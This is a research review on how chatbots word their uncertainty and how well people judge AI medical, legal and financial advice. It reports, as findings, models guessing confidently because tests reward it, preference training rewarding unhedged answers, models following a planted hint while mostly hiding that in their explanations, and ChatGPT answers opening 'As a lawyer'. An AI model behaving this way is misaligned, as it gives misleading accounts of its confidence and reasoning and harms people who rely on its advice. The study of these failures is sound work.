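Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared this measure with the doubt that small models expressed in words. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.34 across three sets of trivia questions. The researchers then averaged the numbers inside the model as it processed the questions, and subtracted the average for questions it answered confidently from the average for questions it answered with doubt. Adding this difference to the model's internal state made its wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more assured.

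Ji and colleagues made models express more uncertainty when semantic entropy was high, which cut confident false answers by about 30% on average. The models also refused to answer more often, which some users may dislike. With Mistral 7B, confident false answers fell from 46.9% to 29.1% and correct answers from 45.3% to 43.4%, while refusals rose from 7.8% to 21.2%.

This method needs access to the model's internals and must be applied each time the model answers. Tao and colleagues, who built the scale for hedges, instead trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to match its wording to its confidence. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, sorted the questions into five levels of confidence by how far the answers agreed, and trained the model on sentences worded to match each level. On a set of ordinary search questions, the AUC of the model's default wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and its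 calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the harder SimpleQA questions, AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

A third approach leaves the model alone and edits what it writes. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the confidence $\mu$ behind an answer, then correct it with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they know:

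$$\mu' = \sigma\left(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\right)$$

Here $\text{logit}(\mu)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. The software looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Across five models, this cut calibration error by up to 58%. A measure of how surprised a reader would be to learn the truth fell by up to 66%.

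The formula can improve calibration but not discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged as long as $w$ is positive. Any gain in discrimination has to come from a better starting estimate, such as semantic entropy, which adds information that the model's original hedges lack. Yeh and colleagues used three language models in place of human readers, so the gains depend on people reading hedges much as those models do.

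All three methods can rely on agreement between repeated answers, which doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. A model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it every time. If a chatbot wrongly answers 325 mg in all ten attempts, a system that hedges only when the attempts disagree will state that dose without hedging.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace much of the problem to grading. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. On average, answering earns

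$$p - (1-p)L$$

so it beats abstaining whenever

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. If the penalty is one point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" could still score lower under its guidelines than a passable answer with factual errors.

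*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how the ranking of two models can reverse when errors are penalized. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. But if each right answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5 mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. GPT-5 mini didn't know less than o4-mini. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted, GPT-5 mini guessed too, and got slightly more right than o4-mini.

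They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, then compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table gives the percentages of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The incorrect percentages were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
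| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The remedy removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

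The arithmetic is sound, but it's less certain how much it explains. The experiments show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't show that developers train models to guess for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini even though it abstained on nearly two thirds of these questions, so accuracy can't be all that developers care about. The argument is also better at explaining why a model answers at all than at explaining the tone of the answer. A grader looking for "81 mg" will normally give the same point for "probably 81 mg", so hedging doesn't lower the score on such a test.

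### How preference training can reward assurance

Tone matters more in preference training, a common part of post-training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards. A common formula for the chance that answer A beats answer B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

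where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards. Suppose raters see two versions of the same answer, one with a hedge and one without, and choose the unhedged one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score it about 0.4 higher. The chatbot can collect that bonus on every answer by dropping its hedges, whether or not the answer is right.

Raters do seem to have such a preference. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied comparison data of this kind and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The bias is harmless when raters know that an answer is correct, since a hedge on a correct answer adds little. It does more damage when they can't check. They are then like the people in the photograph experiments who never learned the true weights and followed confident advisers more closely.

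A later comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues included versions of Qwen3 from before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, in both their hedges and their numerical scores. This is evidence against the idea that post-training simply teaches models to bluff.

The two findings are compatible, though. Tao and colleagues asked for uncertainty, and post-training teaches models to follow such requests. A model can learn to hedge well on request and still learn to avoid hedging otherwise because users prefer answers without it. That would fit the gap between default and requested hedging in models such as Claude Sonnet 4. But post-training combines several methods, so comparing models before and after it can't isolate the effect of raters' preferences. A direct test would be to train two copies of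 one model on ratings that differ only in how they score hedges, then compare how the copies word their answers by default.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also warn users in general terms, for instance by saying they are not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 models' answers to the questions and 0.97% of the 2025 models' answers. For images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

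Even a disclaimer that appears on every medical answer might prompt some people to check. But the decline in disclaimers doesn't mean that chatbots have stopped recommending doctors, because the study counted that advice as a disclaimer only if the answer also acknowledged the AI's own limits. Neither of the aspirin replies at the start of this report would have counted.

Warnings about the danger itself are still common. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 everyday safety questions, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, and 90.8% of the answers included a caution. The share was 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician.

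## Rating experiments: whether readers can tell sound advice from unsound

Hedges are a poor guide to whether a chatbot is right, but readers may also notice a vague explanation, a claim that conflicts with something they know, or advice that skips part of the question. Rating experiments test how well readers can judge advice from such signs. Researchers show each participant some answers from a fixed set and ask how valid, trustworthy or likely to be right each one is.

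### Medical answers that physicians had graded

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran three such experiments, with about 100 people each, for *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* later published as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians then judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). Using these grades, the researchers picked 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate AI answers, and added 30 by the HealthTap doctors. Each participant read ten of the 90.

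In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. Their accuracy was about what chance would produce, at 50% for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 on a five-point scale, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They rated validity as yes or no and everything else on a scale from 1 to 5.

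| Rating | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

The paper mainly compares AI answers with doctors' answers. Accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on the first three ratings, and inaccurate AI answers did about as well as doctors' answers. Testing whether readers can tell sound advice from unsound requires comparing the accurate AI answers with the inaccurate ones. Readers rated the accurate ones higher on validity, trust and completeness, but none of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18).

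Readers may still have seen a small difference, which an experiment with 30 answers of each kind can easily miss. The published averages allow a rough estimate of its size. Readers called 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones valid, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.54. The gap in trust is about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.56 if the ratings follow a bell curve. The results are therefore as consistent with a weak ability to tell the answers apart as with no ability at all.

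The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison. They were quick forum replies, and one that the paper prints, on how to tape fingers for American football, misspells "circulation" and leaves a bracket open. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than even the inaccurate AI answers (3.97 against 4.48 out of 5). Shekar and colleagues found no significant differences in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, but these measures don't detect typing errors or muddled sentences. People who preferred GPT-3 to these doctors might not have preferred it to a carefully written leaflet.

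Each participant in the third experiment read at the start that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. The labels had little effect on most ratings, but trust in accurate AI answers averaged 4.55 under the doctor label and 4.10 under each of the others. For inaccurate AI answers, the doctor label made no significant difference (4.09, against 3.93 under the AI label). Shekar and colleagues infer that a trusted source and a good answer reinforce each other. If so, readers must have sensed which answers were good. But the researchers report no direct test of whether the doctor label raised trust in accurate answers more than in inaccurate ones, and a significant effect for one group but not the other doesn't establish that.

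### How wrong the inaccurate answers were

Trusting an answer from the inaccurate group was not necessarily a mistake, because the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. An answer went into the group if three of the four physicians chose "maybe", which the instructions defined as information that is open to debate or depends on the situation.

The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to grade the same AI answers, mixed with the doctors' answers, without knowing the source. Three of the original physicians also graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source. The table gives the average accuracy score, which is the sum of three physicians' grades and can range from 3 to 9.

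| Physicians | AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the source | 7.00 | 8.12 |
| Did not know the source | 8.11 | 8.24 |

Without labels, the physicians scored the AI almost as highly as the doctors, and the difference was not significant. Different physicians did the two rounds, so some of the change could come from stricter graders. But the original physicians gave the doctors' answers nearly the same score as the new group did, which suggests that they were harder on the AI in particular. (The abstract states that experts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors'. In the paper's own tables, the doctors' averages are higher in every comparison.)

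Some of the answers that lay readers "overtrusted" were probably ones that a physician who didn't know the source would have accepted. The original grading put 44% of the 150 AI answers in the inaccurate group. With three graders, the paper's cut-off for that group is a score of 6 or below out of 9. The physicians who didn't know the source gave an average score of 8.11, which is possible only if at most 30% of the answers fell that low, so they must have found fewer inaccurate answers.

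### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues studied whether lay people would act on legal advice. They wrote 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a British online forum. ChatGPT-4o and a specialist lawyer each wrote a short answer to every problem. The 288 participants across three experiments all lived in the UK and spoke fluent English. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

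The first experiment had 100 participants, half of whom knew who had written each answer. Those who didn't know gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who did know gave 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, 78 new people rated unlabelled answers and again preferred ChatGPT's advice, but by a smaller margin, 7.08 to 6.82. The evidence that labels reduce this preference is weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if labels changed the gap as if they didn't.

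In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Their AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. They did better than the readers of medical answers, perhaps because the legal answers were longer, averaging well over 100 words compared with fewer than 50 for the medical ones. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected which advice came from ChatGPT and preferred it anyway.

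The reason for the preference is unclear. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) and scored as harder to read, so neither length nor simple language can explain it. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while chatbots often sound too sure. In one problem, a landlord had told a tenant that a dog was allowed, despite a written ban on pets. The lawyer called one of the tenant's arguments "a hard argument to make" and spent most of the answer on whether a spoken agreement can change a lease. ChatGPT listed some relevant laws and recommended negotiating, then seeking advice.

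The wording of three of ChatGPT's answers may also have contributed to the preference. In the first two experiments, participants saw these answers with openings such as "As a lawyer" and "As your legal advisor". The researchers removed the openings before the third experiment because they would have misled people who were guessing the source. Three answers out of 18 probably didn't create the whole preference.

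Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so they can't say whether people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's. Some of the printed examples are concerning. In one, a father received a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT explained what that section forbids. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained that instead. In another, a homeowner's council rejected a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying, while the lawyer pointed out that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material. A reader who doesn't know planning law can't tell from ChatGPT's answer that this point is missing.

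### The same financial advice in three styles

When an AI and a professional write separate answers, readers may be responding to what the advice recommends or to how it reads. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, separated the two by preparing three versions of the same advice for each of eight personal finance problems. All three had the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning. The AI version was neutral and analytical. The expert version was structured and built on general principles, as a certified financial planner might write it. The peer version was informal and drew on personal experience, like an online forum post.

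Each of the 285 American participants read advice on four of the problems and rated it in ten ways. The expert style scored better than the AI style on nine of the ten ratings, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. People found the expert version easier to read and better suited to the person's situation, and said they would trust it more and be more likely to rely on it. They also thought it less likely to cause financial harm and less likely to mislead somebody who knew little about money, although both versions made the same recommendation. On the tenth rating, how well the advice acknowledged risks, the AI style scored about as well as the expert style and better than the peer style.

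The peer style was the easiest to read, but people thought its author knew less than the AI, and they trusted it no more than the AI style. So being easy to read isn't enough to make people trust advice, and a casual tone can make them trust it less.

Some participants saw correct labels, some saw none and some saw false ones. Without labels, the expert style still scored higher than the AI style on eight ratings, so prejudice against the word "AI" doesn't fully explain the preference. Correct labels made little difference. False labels, which attributed the advice to another source, raised the AI style's ratings for overall quality and for fit with the person's situation by 0.42 standard deviations.

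Rewriting advice in an expert style, without changing its substance, raised trust by 0.24 standard deviations. In the medical experiment, trust in accurate and inaccurate AI answers differed by a similar amount, about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in topic, scale and participants.

### Why readers preferred the AI in two studies and the expert in the third

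These results seem to conflict, but the studies compared different things.

| Study | Texts compared | What differed | Accuracy of the advice | Preferred without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 and doctors on a forum | Content, style and accuracy | Graded for AI answers | AI |
| Schneiders and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and lawyers | Content and style | Not checked | AI |
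| Kapadia and colleagues | Three versions of the same advice | Style only | The same in all versions | Expert style |

In the medical and legal studies, the experts were busy and wrote short replies to strangers, a format that suited the AI better. Schneiders and colleagues point out that a lawyer would rarely give a client one paragraph of advice, and that the lawyers in their study often took days or weeks to reply. In the financial study, the researchers gave the expert version a polished style and the AI version a dry one. Readers may have preferred the better presentation in each study. Kapadia and colleagues warn that their texts don't represent AI assistants in general, and a real chatbot can write in the expert style if asked.

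Findings about labels are more consistent. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people about health information written by either a language model or human professionals, and varied the label regardless of who wrote the text. People trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, but they trusted both more when the label named a human professional. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings.

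Of these studies, only the one by Shekar and colleagues varied accuracy, and its grades are questionable. The others show that readers respond to style and labels, which is a reason to expect mistakes, but they don't measure how often readers make them.

### Judging the probability that an answer is right

Steyvers and colleagues measured this more directly by using questions with known answers and asking readers how likely the AI's answer was to be correct. They used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, in ten subjects from high-school to professional level, and 336 short-answer trivia questions for GPT-4o mini.

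The researchers first recorded each model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They then had the models explain their answers. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had altered to sound more or less sure. The table's rows for matched wording come from the second experiment.

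| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error of model confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

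Readers given ordinary explanations were only a little better than chance at judging the models' answers, and much worse than the models' own confidence. There was no good evidence that people who thought they knew a subject well were better at judging GPT-3.5's answers in it. Their AUC was 0.60, against 0.58 for the rest.

Even the small advantage over guessing may not have come from the explanations. The right and wrong answers belonged to different questions. Someone who ignored the explanations and gave lower ratings on questions that looked hard could have scored above 0.5, since the models made more mistakes on hard questions. A later experiment, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), avoids this problem by using a true and a false answer to the same question.

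Readers were also overconfident, at least about multiple-choice answers, though this may be partly because the questions were hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Readers who relied on their usual expectations of a chatbot would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment but been much closer on the full sample. The poor AUC is harder to explain this way, since it doesn't depend on how highly readers rate the model overall.

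### Longer explanations and stated doubt

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation. These combined three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths (long, short or only the statement of confidence). GPT-3.5's long explanations ran to about 115 words and its short ones to 34. Each participant saw only one version for any question.

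Stated doubt strongly affected readers' confidence, which was highest after "I am sure", lower after "I am somewhat sure", and much lower still after "I am not sure". People can evidently understand these phrases when a chatbot uses them.

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, which is no real difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the stated levels of doubt without regard to whether the model was right, which added noise to people's ratings. In the legal study, readers preferred the shorter answers, but those also differed in content and author. Steyvers and colleagues varied length while keeping the question and answer the same, so their result is better evidence about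 the effect of length.

They then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. In these ratings, readers' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. Matching closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between the readers and the models.

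The estimate may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, they had the two multiple-choice models rewrite their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone, and matching produced an AUC of 0.68 or 0.69.

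Matched wording might work better in practice than in the experiment, because the participants saw many hedges that had nothing to do with the model's confidence. People who use a chatbot with reliable hedges, and sometimes find out whether its answers were right, might learn to give those hedges more weight.

The altered explanations changed the reasons as well as the tone, however. Steyvers and colleagues told the models to explain why they were not sure, and the models gave reasons whether or not good ones existed. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but its long "not sure" explanation said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The short version ended with a different answer. Some readers may have lost confidence because the explanation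 was bad, not because it expressed doubt. Other experiments add hedges to answers without rewriting the reasons, which better isolates the effect of expressed doubt.

### Better judgement without better decisions

After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which got 52% right alone, and 45% right with PaLM 2, which got 47% right alone. When they disagreed with a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The answers they rejected were somewhat less accurate than the models' answers overall, but the ones they chose instead were even less accurate.

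Matched wording helped readers tell which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own choices more accurate. On a four-option question, knowing that one option is probably wrong still leaves three others, and most participants didn't know enough to choose among them. In such cases, following the model can be the best available decision even for someone who rightly distrusts it.

Participants in the experiment could not ask an expert, look the answer up or leave the question blank. If a chatbot tells the pregnant woman with two conflicting aspirin doses that it isn't sure of the dose, she can ring her obstetrician instead of working out the right one herself. The lack of improvement therefore shows that warnings can't replace knowledge, but it doesn't show that they are useless to people who can get help.

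### Newer models and more realistic conditions

The medical, legal and general-knowledge experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all of which are several generations old. Today's models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a reader who trusts every answer will be right more often, but won't necessarily be better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate chatbot answers in three rounds, found that evaluators got worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Newer models generally write more plausible answers, so their errors may be both rarer and harder to spot.

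*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on newer models, using answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, possible harm and similar qualities, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy, clear and easy to act on they were. No rater knew which model had written which answer. The physicians' ratings differed between models, while the lay ratings barely did. That fits the older findings, but ten lay raters are very few, and the two groups rated different qualities. Lay people might find three answers equally clear and still be able to say which was least accurate.

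Afolabi and colleagues also show why a reader can learn so little from an explanation. They gave the same models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. A reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that the model had largely taken from the hint. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens without hints, because once a model has committed to an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

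On the models' side, the gap that Steyvers and colleagues found could still narrow, but only up to a point. Yona and colleagues reviewed published tests of how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In one set of 30 model-task combinations, the average AUC was 0.79. In their own simulation, with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% only by discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. Even if a chatbot reported its confidence perfectly and readers understood it perfectly, many sound answers would be marked doubtful or some unsound ones marked safe.

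The experiments also differ from real use because participants rated answers to other people's problems, with nothing at stake. Someone asking about her own symptoms may notice that an answer ignores something a stranger wouldn't know, or she may want reassurance so badly that she overlooks the omission.

Real users can also check an answer, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked people not to look up the trivia questions. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness that AI makes mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. People may overstate how often they do this, but those who do check can catch errors that look convincing. An AUC of 0.6 describes only how well people can tell correct answers from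 incorrect ones before checking.

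## Conversation experiments: what people decide after talking to an AI adviser

In conversation experiments, participants talk to a system about a problem and then make a decision, so researchers can observe reliance directly instead of asking people whether they would follow the advice. Participants write their own questions, as someone with a real problem must, and the chatbot's reply depends on what they think to mention. In rating experiments, people read finished answers to questions someone else wrote.

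### Medical advice for 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran the largest experiment of this kind on self-diagnosis. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. The scenario includes a distracting detail, that he has just finished stressful exams, along with an important clue, that it hurts him to look down. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and should go to hospital at once.

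The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, treated their scenario as if it were happening to them at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source, and most of that group used a search engine. Everyone then said which medical condition they suspected and what they would do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

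When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and the right action in under 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming the condition. Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford, who led the team, told Science News that the difference in naming the condition was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

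VentureBeat's article, on an earlier version of the paper, has two more figures that help to show where the information was lost.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% |
| Participants with a chatbot, in their final answer | under 34.5% |
| Participants in the control group, in their final answer | 47.0% |

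### What users left out

The first drop, from 94.9% to 65.7%, happened because participants gave the model less information than the full scenario contained. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to follow takeaway meals, but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. About half of the mistakes in the conversations came from omissions like this, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report.

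Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. One called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o said to go to the emergency room.

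"Suddenly" is a real clue, so GPT-4o reasonably treated the second message with more alarm. But it could have asked the first person how the headache began. Its advice to that person would have suited someone with a migraine, and nothing in the reply indicated that one more fact would change it. The participant couldn't have noticed the problem without already knowing that the speed of onset matters.

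Andrew Bean told the New York Times that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. OpenAI says ChatGPT's current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the experiment.

### What users did with right and wrong suggestions

The second drop, from 65.7% to under 34.5%, happened after the chatbot had given the right answer. At least 31 in every 100 GPT-4o users, nearly half of those who saw a relevant condition in the conversation, left it out of their final answer. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, a report for the British Medical Association's magazine, similarly reports that the right diagnosis often came up during the chat, but that by the end the participant no longer considered it a real possibility.

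Bean and colleagues say that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, and that people struggled with the mixture. If every GPT-4o conversation that named a relevant condition had also named a wrong one, and users had chosen between them at random, about 33% would have ended up with the right condition, which is close to the real result. If users could reliably recognise the right suggestion, the figure would have been about 66%. This doesn't prove that participants chose at random, because conversations varied and participants could name more than one condition.

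This task is harder than the one in most rating experiments, where people judge a single answer, because participants had to compare suggestions that all came from the same source in the same assured style. Mahdi also says that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once. A chatbot working from partial information may suggest one condition early on and a different one later, and the user has to decide which suggestion has better evidence behind it.

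The researchers also had a language model play the patient. They told it to use everyday language, avoid using medical knowledge, and work out what was wrong with the help of the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. So the conversations could go much better when the patient passed on the details well and recognised a good suggestion, although the model probably couldn't ignore its medical knowledge completely. The result also means that a developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients will overestimate how much it helps people.

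The models themselves chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so even someone who followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place for care. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested to the New York Times that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get little practice at the judgements doctors learn from experience.

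Participants were not in pain. Somebody with a real headache can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and might take a frightening suggestion more seriously. The experiment took place in late 2024 with models that were then state of the art, and OpenAI says its newer ones are much better at health questions. Better medical knowledge would probably help people choose the right action, but it would help less with naming conditions, because the models were already right 94.9% of the time with full information. More follow-up questions could reduce the first drop, but people would still have to choose among the suggestions.

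### Investment advice from advisers that understood the client and ones that did not

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when an adviser lacks information about them. The participants were people at a university who were interested in investing. Each read a short story about a fictional investor, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends, and played that investor in conversation with an AI adviser. The adviser was Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even in late 2024, when the experiment took place.

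The adviser first interviewed the participant for about five minutes to find out the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three main preferences it met.

The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's by using Spearman's rank correlation. If no stocks are tied, it is

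$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of stocks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of stock $i$. With four stocks, this simplifies to one minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. Someone who swaps the expert's first and second choices scores 0.8. Someone who puts the expert's first choice third, and leaves the others in order, scores 0.4.

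In one study, 29 people tried both a basic adviser, which had no access to what they said in the interview, and a personalised adviser, which had a summary of it. In the other study, 31 people tried two personalised advisers with different personalities. The table shows the average correlation. An adviser counts as having understood the client if the summary captured more than half of the investor's preferences.

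| Adviser | All clients | Clients it understood | Clients it misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Participants with the basic adviser did little better than they would have by ranking the stocks at random. They did significantly better with a personalised adviser that had understood them. When it had misunderstood them, they tended to rank less suitable stocks above more suitable ones. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a badly informed adviser steers people towards unsuitable stocks.

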